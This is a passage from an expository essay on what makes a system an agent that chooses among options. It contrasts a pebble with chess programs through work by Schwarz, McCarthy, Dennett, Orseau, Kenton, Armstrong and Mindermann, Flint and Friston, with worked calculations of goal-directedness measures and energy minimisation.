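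### Where the list of options comes from

In chess, the rules supply the list of options. A forum commenter compared this with foraging in a forest, where the options might include "lay low and conserve energy", "shift to smaller prey" and "travel towards the sun". The forest doesn't supply these options, so something has to construct them from a continuous range of possible behaviour before they can be compared. Another commenter thought picking the highest payoff was trivial compared with producing the list and the payoffs. Everyday choices can also require a search to find the options. A third commenter described walking into the kitchen for dessert and listing the possibilities by remembering what was in the fridge and cupboards, or by looking.

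Schwarz argues that decision theory can't take an agent's list of options for granted, because we can't predict what she will do from her beliefs and desires alone. He contrasts someone falling out of a helicopter, who will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, with a hiker at a junction, whose turn depends on her beliefs and desires. On his account, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if different beliefs or desires would lead to it. The pebble is always in the position of the person falling, because it has no beliefs or desires that could be different.

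Schwarz then proposes two conditions for the list. Under *Ability*, the agent must be able to bring about everything on it. If the hiker's list included lifting off into the sky, that option might have the highest expected payoff, and decision theory would recommend it even though she can't do it. Under *Cover*, everything she can bring about must follow from some option on the list, so the list can't leave out turning right. These are conditions on a good model of a decision. A system can consider options without meeting them, as when a hiker seriously considers jumping a stream that is too wide for her.

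The Cover condition also makes some lists very long. An experienced marksman controls his aim so finely that, in effect, he chooses between thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. He has no description of most of them, and Schwarz doesn't think that he must compare them consciously. A robot's motor commands offer a way to handle such lists. The robot needs a label for each command, which its design supplies, and an estimate of what will follow, which it can learn from experience. For example, it might give a certain command a 0.8 probability of moving it left and a 0.2 probability of leaving it in place, then change both to 0.5 if it learns that the floor is more likely to be slippery. This works well for single movements, but it doesn't explain how a forager arrives at an option like shifting to smaller prey, which covers a long series of movements.

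The list also depends on where we draw the chooser's boundary. McCarthy defines what a part of a system *can* do by disconnecting its outputs and asking what would happen if other signals replaced them. In one of his examples, part 2 starts at 0, adds whatever signals it receives and never decreases. Part 1 sends it a 2, so part 2 goes to 2. If part 1 had sent a 1, part 2 would have gone to 1. McCarthy concludes that part 1 can put part 2 in state 1 but won't.

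When McCarthy applies this to a person, what the person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak. But he can ride a unicycle without having learned, because the right signals would keep him upright. If we suppose that an organ of will sends decisions to the rest of the brain, and cut between the two, he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks each of these meanings of "can" is useful and none is the best.

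On this definition, what something can do depends on its place in a larger system, not on what is inside it. A pebble resting on a doorbell can stop the ringing, because the ringing would stop if the pebble pressed less hard. McCarthy calls this the external aspect of free will and distinguishes it from the introspective aspect, which is the agent's knowledge of what it can achieve. The pebble has no such knowledge, which requires the right internal structure, and McCarthy thinks even chess programs have little of it. They score moves one at a time, while a human player can also consider the moves as a set and see that a position is cramped because so few of them avoid disaster.

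## Judging agency from behaviour, simplicity and adaptation

McCarthy's criterion requires an observer to know how a system works inside, which is easy for a chess program and very hard for a brain. Other writers have proposed criteria that don't require finding options inside the system. Some involve comparing explanations of the system's behaviour, and others involve checking whether the behaviour would change if its effects were different. If one of these criteria separated the pebble from the chess program, it might not matter that nobody can yet find the rejected comment in Barta's brain.

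### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's composition. From the design stance, we rely on what the system is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how its circuits work. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to capture her undefended queen. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

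*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path and not another, so it is easier to use Newton's laws from the start.

The pebble on a slope fails for a similar reason. Someone who assumes that it wants to be as low as possible will expect it to climb out of its hollow and continue to the valley floor, which it never does. She can correct her prediction by adding that it only wants to go down from where it is, but that correction comes from mechanics, and the talk of wanting adds nothing to the prediction.

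Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because a mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as a goal-directed one, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

For the game-playing computer, they use the policy network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. This neural network can play at a high level even without the program's usual search through future positions. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. The network therefore strongly invites the intentional stance, although it is entirely reactive. This suggests that the stance tracks something other than whether a system considers alternatives.

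How useful it is to attribute goals to a system also depends on who is predicting its behaviour. Someone who could calculate every voltage in a chess computer would not need to attribute goals to it, but her ability to do this would not change how the computer chose its moves.

### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent if the best description names a goal and derives the outputs from it. Let x be the inputs the system received and y the outputs it produced. An observer has a collection of possible device descriptions, which together give y a probability M_d(y | x), and a collection of possible agent descriptions, which together give it a probability M_g(y | x). If she starts by considering the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' theorem,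 the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description specifies the next move from the triangle's last move and whatever is in the cell ahead. In an agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the best route, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The score for each kind of description is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the path, so lower is better.

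When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device descriptions scored 18.16 and the agent descriptions 11.31. A lower score means a more probable path, so the difference of 6.85 means that the agent descriptions made the path e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable. The probability that the triangle was an agent was therefore about 0.999. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions scored 18.01 and the agent descriptions 37.48, so it was almost certainly a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. This method therefore allows an agent to make mistakes, unlike the payoff table copied from the laws.

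A pebble would probably count as a device. Released from different points on a hillside, it ends up in different hollows. An observer who describes it as an agent has to give it a new goal each time, while the rule "move to the lowest neighbouring point" covers every release. However, this depends on which goals she allows. If one of them is to always take the steepest way down, the agent description predicts the pebble's path just as well. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, and call their probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

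MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree instead of choosing between two categories. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision,

MEG_U(π) = the maximum over π′ of E_π[log π′(a | s) − log(1/n)].

Here π gives the probabilities with which the system acts, a is its action, s is what it observes, n is the number of possible actions and E_π is the average over what the system does. U is the utility function that represents the supposed goal. Each π′ models a system that achieves a certain average utility and otherwise acts as randomly as possible, hence "maximum entropy" in the name. Different models represent different levels of competence, so a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing a goal.

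In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best model also gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions. A mouse that always went the other way would also score 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

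The formula also applies to a pebble on a board that tilts left or right with equal probability, with a utility of +1 if the pebble ends up at the lower end and −1 otherwise. The pebble always rolls to the lower end, so if rolling left and rolling right both count as possible actions, it scores 0.69, well above the mouse that gets its cheese four times in five. But an observer could also count only one possible action in each situation. Then n = 1, and the pebble scores 0 because log 1 = 0. The pebble problem is about which count is right, and the formula does not determine that.

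MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that every deterministic system gets the maximum score if one measures its goals over its own actions and allows a broad enough class of utility functions. This is the same problem as the copied payoff table. They avoid it by measuring goals over other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This rules out a utility function that only rewards the pebble for rolling, but not one that rewards it for being low.

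### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

These methods all assume some connection between a system's goals and its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues, for example, assume that an agent usually takes the best route to its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the case where an observer doesn't know how rational the system is.

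They represent behaviour as a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. A pair of planner and reward function fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

Many pairs of goal and ability fit the same behaviour. An observer who sees only that someone keeps buying cigarettes cannot tell whether she wants to smoke and is good at getting what she wants, or wants to stop and is bad at it.

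Armstrong and Mindermann describe several "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy whatsoever. Applied to the pebble, two of them are:

1. *The pebble wants nothing.* R is zero for every action, and the planner produces the pebble's actual behaviour whatever R is.
2. *The pebble wants exactly what it does.* R is the copied payoff table, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

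Reversing the signs in the second pair gives another pair, in which the pebble hates rolling downhill more than anything else and its planner always picks the action the pebble hates most.

It is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations will eliminate such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function yields the policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into either of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pair is therefore longer by at most some small constant c:

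K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c.

The constant is small in any reasonable programming language, although one could invent a language that made it large. By a similar argument, any pair that fits has a counterpart of about the same complexity that also fits but has all the rewards reversed. The observer therefore cannot even tell from simplicity alone whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

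Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must encode many facts about human biases. They argue for this but do not prove it. In a forum discussion, a critic compared the problem to dividing the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, where people do rely on simplicity. But even if the conjecture is false, the degenerate pairs are still within c of the simplest one, so simplicity could favour the reasonable pair only slightly.

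This bears on Nesov's suggestion that different starting points for interpretation would lead to much the same preferences for a human, but not for a rock. Nobody seems to have shown this. The result counts against it if the interpreter has only behaviour and simplicity to go on, since a human's behaviour supports reversed preferences about as well as a pebble's does. However, Nesov was thinking of a person's internal structure, and he expected the interpreter to need some initial assumptions about preference. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that people must share "normative assumptions" they did not learn from observation, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Some of the convergence Nesov expected might therefore come from similarities between the interpreters, and not from the person they are interpreting.

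### Changing what an action does

An observer who can intervene on a system has more evidence than its past behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

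They use the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues, whose method considers only what a system actually does and so may classify the rock as an agent. They add that if a system makes only a single two-way choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal to the system cannot shorten it.

Their own test uses causal models. A mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 chance of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 chance of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.30 chance. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will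 choose left.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from *mechanism variables*, which describe the rule that produces each ordinary variable. The mouse's rule for choosing depends on the rule for placing the cheese. To test whether this dependence makes the choice a decision, the experimenter removes the effects of the choice, for example by making the mouse land on the left whatever it chooses. If the mouse was adapting for the sake of the cheese, its rule should stop responding to where the cheese is. To find out the mouse's goal, she makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals under certain assumptions,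 such as that every agent maximises its expected utility.

The pebble fails this test. Tilting the slope the other way makes the pebble roll the other way, but the tilt comes before the rolling and doesn't change what the rolling leads to. If the experimenter changed the effects by putting a crusher at the bottom of the slope, the pebble would still roll into it, however often she repeated the experiment with similar pebbles. So the pebble doesn't count as an agent under this test, even though it got a perfect score for goal-directedness on the tilting board.

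Harder cases depend on whether one counts the process that made the system:

| System | Change in what its action does | What the system does | What its maker would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | Still switches the heater on when the room is cold | A designer who knew would have built it differently |
| Lookup table with one entry, 0 | Returning 10 now pays best | Still returns 0 | A programmer who knew would have entered 10 |
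| Trained network that no longer learns | The command "left" now moves it right | Still sends "left" | Training in the new conditions would have produced another policy |
| River pebble | Rolling downhill now leads to a crusher | Still rolls | The river would have shaped it in the same way |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that neither a thermostat nor a trained network is an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with its designers is one, and so is the process that trains the network. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A pebble is not an agent, either by itself or together with the process that produced it. But if a plumber picked it out to block a pipe, the plumber and the pebble together form an agent, because she would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe.

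How we judge a trained network also depends on its input. A network with fixed weights could still adapt if its input included the information that "left" and "right" had been swapped, much as a person adapts when told that the hot and cold taps are reversed.

The definition assumes that someone makes the system aware of the change, so it is hard to apply to chess programs. If stalemate became a win, a searching program would adapt once a programmer edited its stalemate rule. But if editing counts as making a program aware, a lookup table can adapt too, because the programmer can replace its entries. One way to separate the two is to count only edits that describe the effects of actions, not edits that state which action to take. The searching program can use the fact that stalemate now wins, but the table can't because it stores only moves.

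*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition and calls the property *functional agency* to make clear that it concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences. The test applies whether or not the searching program or the thermostat's designer is conscious.

### Asking what a system would do

The Intentional Agency Experiment, a proposal from an online forum, uses a hypothetical change in the world instead of a real one. To test whether a system takes action A to achieve goal G, an observer asks what the system would do if A could not lead to G, that is, if P(G | A) = 0. If the system would give up A, this is evidence that it takes A to achieve G. Over many such questions, a system can show more or less agency, on a scale from rocks through ants to humans and beyond.

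A reader objected that the experiment does not distinguish a rock from an ant. Wherever a rock is released in a bowl, it behaves as though it wanted to follow a certain path to the bottom. That path may be a complicated goal, but this shouldn't count against the rock. The reader also pointed out that the procedure records only the actions a system takes, not the ones available to it, so it cannot tell a rock that could float but decides to roll from one that can only roll.

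The proposer replied that no one can ask a rock or an ant to consider a hypothetical world. If an experimenter puts an obstacle in the ant's way and the ant gets round it, this shows only that the obstacle did not make action A useless for reaching goal G, not that the ant chose a different action. Ideally, the system would imagine a world in which everything is as usual until an all-powerful being intervenes at the last moment to prevent G. The proposer also denied that a rock balanced on a mountain peak has possible actions merely because a coarse description leaves its path open.

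The reader then suggested that agency might depend on whether a system's circuitry represents other possible worlds. On this view, a thermostat reacts to more than a rock does but has no actions, because it only detects which of two states it is in and responds.

This brings the experiment much closer than the other criteria to testing whether a system considers alternatives. It excludes the pebble because the pebble cannot take in a question about a hypothetical world. But that is a fact about what is inside the pebble, so the experiment raises the question that behavioural criteria were supposed to avoid. A large enough lookup table could also pass every round without comparing anything, because it could contain a suitable answer to each hypothetical question.

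### The observer's choice of frame

If an observer may attribute any beliefs and goals she likes, she can presumably find some that fit a pebble. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look for constraints on this freedom. They use an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each physical state of a system probabilities that represent its beliefs about the outside world. When the system receives an input and changes state, the beliefs assigned to the new state must follow from the earlier ones by Bayes' theorem. To count as pursuing a goal, the system must also take the best actions given those beliefs, in a decision problem where it cannot observe everything that matters.

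These conditions exclude many interpretations, but apparently not trivial ones. Suppose an observer says that the pebble believes in a world with only one possible state, where every action brings the same reward. No evidence could change that belief, so it never violates Bayes' theorem, and whatever the pebble does is optimal because all actions are equally good. To exclude the pebble, one would have to require that the beliefs and goals be interesting in some way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same research programme, interprets only a system's outward behaviour, so internal states no longer constrain the interpretation.

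Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such extra requirements are unavoidable. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer can settle each of these only relative to a prior choice:

- *Boundary.* A person who feels her way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
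- *Source of action.* Whether a system produces its own behaviour depends on which causal variables the observer uses.
- *Goal.* One can say that a rock's goal is to roll down the hill, or to convince all observers that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

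They call the four choices together a *reference frame* and conclude that a system has or lacks agency only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

Kenton and colleagues partly agree, noting that leaving a variable out of a causal model can change which of the others count as decisions. For example, suppose a model of a blocked pipe includes the pipe's width, the pebble's size and the flow of water, but not the plumber. In this model, the pebble's size changes with the pipe's width and reduces the flow, so the pebble's size counts as a decision. If the model also includes the plumber, her choice counts as the decision instead.

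This example supports frame-dependence, but it also suggests that some frames are better than others. The model without the plumber predicts that the pebble will adapt to a wider pipe even when she is away, and a simple test would show that it won't. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also propose looking for principles to guide it in future research, and mention predictive power as a candidate. Kenton and colleagues already give some practical rules, such as including only variables that one can measure and change. Speed also depends on a reference frame, since a passenger at rest relative to her train is moving relative to the track. It still isn't a matter of taste, because it has a correct value once the frame is specified.

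Whether a chess program considers alternatives may depend on a frame in this harmless way. An observer has to decide which voltages make up a stored payoff before she can change that payoff and see whether the program's move changes. Once she has decided, the result does not depend on her.

### Pursuing a goal without comparing options

The criteria that rely on behaviour alone cannot detect whether a system considers alternatives. If a search and a lookup table always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, Orseau and colleagues' formula gives them the same probability of being agents, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives them the same degree of goal-directedness.

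Kenton and colleagues' definition uses interventions, but it can also count a system that compares nothing as an agent. They classify the training process of a network as an agent, and such a process can work just by making an action more likely whenever a reward follows it. If the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped, the process will eventually reverse the network's behaviour because the network has sent both commands many times, without anything working out in advance where the commands would lead. Even a system that adapts as soon as it receives information about the effects of its actions need not compare them. The rule with cut-offs at −0.5 and 5 responds immediately to a new value of c without computing any payoffs.

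These criteria detect whether behaviour is directed at a result. They separate the pebble from the mouse if we can change what their movements lead to. Directed behaviour can also be indirect evidence that a system considers alternatives. If a system is told about a thousand unfamiliar changes and responds well to each on its first attempt, it cannot have learned those responses by trial and error in the new conditions. A table of responses covering every case would have to be enormous, so it is more likely that the system works out what its actions would lead to, though a compact rule might also explain its success. MacDermott and colleagues think that methods that reverse engineer a network's algorithm could have advantages over behavioural measures like their own, and they hope to extend their measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states.

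## Whether systems that minimise energy or free energy make choices

A chess program plays the move with the highest payoff, and a ball comes to rest where its potential energy is lower than anywhere nearby. Physicists describe many natural processes as minimising or maximising some quantity. If minimising a quantity is enough for having a preference, almost everything has preferences. Barta used such descriptions to support the pebble argument, giving the examples of a substance that needs a catalyst to reach a lower energy state and a planet that follows the laws of motion.

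### Free energy and least action

In chemistry, *free energy* is a quantity that decreases when a change happens without outside help. At constant temperature and pressure, chemists use the Gibbs free energy,

G = H − TS,

where H is roughly the heat content, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, which is higher the more microscopic arrangements fit the substance's large-scale state.

Hydrogen peroxide has a higher free energy than the water and oxygen it can turn into, but a bottle of it lasts for months because its molecules must first pass through arrangements with more energy than they usually have. A pinch of manganese dioxide, a catalyst, provides a route that needs less energy, and the liquid foams within seconds.

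Barta described such a chemical as moving to the lower state if it could "observe" the catalyst. But the molecules do not detect where the route opened by the catalyst leads. Random collisions push some of them along it, and the products hardly ever recombine. The catalyst also makes the reverse reaction easier, so it does not direct the molecules towards the lower state. The peroxide would break down if someone added manganese dioxide, but only the chemist compares the free energies of the two states.

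Free energy is the wrong quantity for an orbit. If a planet were minimising its energy, it would spiral into the sun, whereas real planets keep almost the same mechanical energy for billions of years. One of Barta's critics suspected as much and suggested the principle of least action instead. The *action* of a path is the kinetic energy K minus the potential energy V, added up over the time the journey takes:

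action = ∫ (K − V) dt.

Suppose a 2 kg puck slides 2 metres across level ice in 2 seconds. At a steady 1 metre per second, its kinetic energy is 1 joule, so the action is 2 joule-seconds. If it covered half a metre in the first second and a metre and a half in the next, its kinetic energy would be 0.25 joules and then 2.25, and the action would be 2.5 joule-seconds. The puck takes the steady path, which has the lower action. Over longer stretches of an orbit, the action has to be stationary but not necessarily a minimum. Stationary means that a tiny change in the path makes almost no difference to the total.

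All the paths in this calculation start and finish at the same places and times. The principle therefore ranks ways of reaching a given end, whereas a preference usually ranks the ends themselves. Nothing in the puck has to add up the action of each path, because Newton's laws give the same motion from the forces acting on the puck at each moment.

### The planet that might want to be a whale

The critic told Barta that he was mistaking a convenient way of writing physical laws for an optimiser's preference. The same outcome can be the maximum or minimum of many different functions. The puck's steady path has the lowest action, but also the lowest top speed of any path that covers the distance in the time. No one could tell by watching the puck whether it prefers low action or a low top speed. The critic added that one can also derive a person's movements from a variational principle, but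 the quantity in that principle has nothing to do with what the person wants.

Saying that a planet wants to minimise its action is therefore as arbitrary as the same critic's suggestion that it wants to be a whale.

Barta first replied that becoming a whale would not minimise the planet's free energy locally. He later said he had meant this only as a quick check. He conceded the point about impossible wishes, but said that the planet had not identified being a whale as a goal it was pursuing, and that its first steps towards becoming one would run into the limits set by free energy. Similarly, water flows downhill but does not jump out of a basin, even if the jump would let it flow further down.

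The rejoinder shows at most that a planet cannot become a whale, but people want plenty of things they cannot have. Barta's critic pointed out that it makes sense to attribute such wishes to people, because an unexpected opportunity may arise and anyone who wants to help needs to know what help would be welcome. Barta was right that the planet has not identified being a whale as its goal, but it has not identified staying in orbit as its goal either.

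### A ball between two valleys

Barta's water in a basin is easier to examine as a ball moving along a line with friction. Let its potential energy at position x be

V(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x.

This curve has two valleys with a barrier between them:

| Position x | V(x) | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| −1.04 | −1.31 | Bottom of the deeper valley |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | Top of the barrier |
| 0.50 | −0.29 | Where someone releases the ball |
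| 0.96 | −0.71 | Bottom of the shallower valley |

The force on the ball is the downhill slope, −4x³ + 4x − 0.3. At x = 0.5 this is 1.2, so the ball moves right. It rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and settles near 0.96. It would have needed at least 0.30 more units of energy to get over the barrier from its starting point.

Nothing in the ball registers the deeper valley. If someone filled that valley with concrete or dug it ten times deeper, a ball released at 0.5 would follow the same path. If someone removed the barrier so that the ground sloped down all the way to the left, the ball would roll into the deeper valley, much as the peroxide breaks down when a catalyst opens an easier route. But the ball would start to move only when the ground beneath it tilted, whereas a hiker who wanted to reach the lower valley and heard about a tunnel would walk uphill to the entrance.

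One commenter in the 2009 discussion thought this sort of behaviour made physical systems poor examples of could/would/should algorithms, since they show no preference between one local minimum and another. Another answered that could/would/should algorithms can't escape local optima either. This is true of many search programs. For example, a program might start at 0.5, compute V at a distance of 0.1 to either side, move to whichever side is lower, and stop when neither is lower than its current position. It gets −0.17 for 0.4 and −0.41 for 0.6, so it moves to 0.6. Four moves later it reaches 1.0, where V is −0.70. It stops there because V is higher at both 0.9 and 1.1, so it misses the deeper valley, as the ball does.

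The program nevertheless computed a value for 0.4, a step it did not take, and its choice depended on that value. If someone had changed that stored value from −0.17 to −0.9 just before the comparison, the program would have moved left. The ball stores no such value for the ground to its left. A system can therefore consider alternatives and still choose badly, because the best one may not be among those it considers.

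The objection does hold for some programs. *Gradient descent*, a standard method of optimisation, computes only the slope at the current point and takes a step downhill. At x = 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, it moves 0.12 to the right, to 0.62, without calculating the value of any other position. It optimises, but it considers no alternatives at that step, and in this respect it is more like the ball than the program that looks both ways.

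### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint deliberately defined optimisation to cover both balls and programs. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. Flint's opening example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run, it corrects the error over the following steps and ends with the same answer. The definition also covers a team of builders who return in the morning to find a wall missing and rebuild it.

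A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, because it reaches the bottom even if someone nudges it on the way. With the two-valley curve, the target set contains both valley floors. A rock lying on a beach does not qualify, because it stays in one piece but doesn't move from a large set of states towards a smaller one. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one. Flint later lists a satellite in orbit as a system that settles into a repeating cycle of target states, which is hard to reconcile with excluding it earlier. The exclusion seems right for an ideal orbit, and it counts against Barta's planet, because nothing would bring the planet back if a passing star shifted its orbit.

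Flint compares the ball with one that a robot looks after. If someone builds a wall across the valley, the lone ball stops at the wall, whereas a capable robot lifts its ball over. Flint regards this as a difference of degree, since the system with the robot copes with more kinds of disturbance.

He draws a sharper contrast by asking whether a microscopic change can give a system a new target. Flipping the sign of a calculation in the robot's memory can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. A microscopic change generally won't make a lone ball roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells. A ball balanced exactly on the barrier between two valleys is only an apparent exception. The slightest push decides where it ends up, but affects only that one descent, whereas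 the change to the robot's memory affects where it takes the ball from any starting point.

This test detects a stored goal, which the pebble lacks, but not stored options. Turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target, and changing a 2 to a 3 in Flint's program makes it find the square root of 3, but neither the thermostat nor the program compares one action with another.

### Friston's free energy principle

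The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed a more ambitious theory, the *free energy principle*, which began as an account of the brain and now extends to physical things in general. According to it, things that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings behave as if they were inferring what is going on outside them. They do so by minimising *variational free energy*, which measures how badly a set of beliefs fits a model and the evidence. For beliefs q about a hidden state h, given an observation s, it is

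F = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(h, s)],

where p(h, s) is the probability that the model gives to h and s together, and the sum covers every possible h.

Suppose someone sees a wet window. In her model, rain has a probability of 0.3, and the window gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability of rain and a wet window is then 0.27, and the probability of a wet window without rain is 0.07. If she thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, the free energy F is 1.29. If she raises the probability of rain to 0.79, the correct value by Bayes' theorem, F falls to its minimum of 1.08.

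This calculation involves no heat or temperature. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that F is called a free energy because it can be written as an energy term minus an entropy, as in thermodynamics. But the "energy" in F measures improbability, and F is not in joules. The fall in the peroxide's Gibbs free energy therefore does not show that the peroxide is inferring anything.

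Their theory divides the world into a "particle", which can be anything from a molecule to a person, and its surroundings. A boundary called a *Markov blanket* separates the two, so that the inside and the outside are statistically independent once one knows the state of the boundary. The boundary has sensory states, which the outside can influence, and active states, which the inside can influence. In a single cell, the surface of the membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments beneath it are active. Friston and colleagues then distinguish several kinds of particle:

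| Kind | Definition | What an observer can say of it |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | Has no active states | Nothing, because its inside never shows in its behaviour |
| Active | Has active states | It may look as if it is inferring what is outside |
| Conservative | Active, with negligible random fluctuations | It looks as if it seeks preferred sensations and information |
| Strange | Conservative, and its active states affect its inside only indirectly | It looks as if it infers its own actions and plans |

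They claim that this rules out panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, because nobody can make claims about the inner workings of inert particles. But Friston also co-wrote *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2021), which supports a panpsychist view of agency and replaces the division between agents and other things with degrees of "interestingness".

Friston and colleagues do not discuss stones, and their example of an inert particle is the interior of a black hole. A stone may not be inert, since heat from its interior warms its surface, which warms the air. It would then be active, and probably conservative, because random fluctuations average out in large objects. It would not be strange, because its surface also heats and cools its interior directly. On this reading, the theory separates a stone from a planner but still allows someone to describe the stone as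 seeking its preferred sensations.

Even a strange particle need not compare actions. Its internal states correspond to a probability distribution over what it might be doing, including actions it is not taking. But the theorist defines the mapping from internal states to that distribution, and the particle doesn't need a separate part to represent each action. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that seems to an observer to search for food. On their account, the fish believes only that the water carries it along in a way that brings food to its mouth, and its movements make that belief come true.

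One free-energy simulation compares options. A simulated viewer looks at a picture of a face and has three hypotheses: the face is upright, inverted or rotated. Before each eye movement, the program computes how much it can expect to learn from looking at each part of the picture, then selects the part with the greatest expected gain. It has values for places it does not look, as a chess program has payoffs for moves it does not play. But this follows from how the program works, not from the general theory, which also applies to particles that compute no such values.

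Friston and colleagues are careful to write that particles "look as if" they infer and plan. They acknowledge the complete class theorem from statistics, by which any behaviour is optimal for any preferences, given suitable prior beliefs. An observer can therefore describe a pebble's descent as the best choice for something with the right beliefs, much as the copied payoff table makes it the best choice for something with the right payoffs. Friston and colleagues conclude that an observer cannot tell from a system's behaviour whether such a description fits its inner workings, though they note that neuroscientists can use invasive methods to study what is inside the boundary.

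### Critics of the free energy principle

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a related criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Statisticians originally used Markov blankets to decide which variables in a model they could ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's followers turned this technique into a claim about the physical boundaries of agents without defending the extra assumptions it needs. They distinguish a scientist who makes inferences with a model from a system that makes inferences within one. If only the scientist has the model, the stone's "beliefs" are part of an observer's description, as the pebble's payoffs are.

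In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) questioned the principle's mathematics. They studied very simple systems, in which each part responds in proportion to the others and random noise disturbs them all, and found that the principle's conditions hold only in a narrow range of cases. Those cases require a symmetry between perception and action that is very unusual in living things. A central step in the argument for the principle also treats the average of a system's movements as if it showed how the system's average state will change. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population of animals maximises its number of offspring on average, which is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's history.

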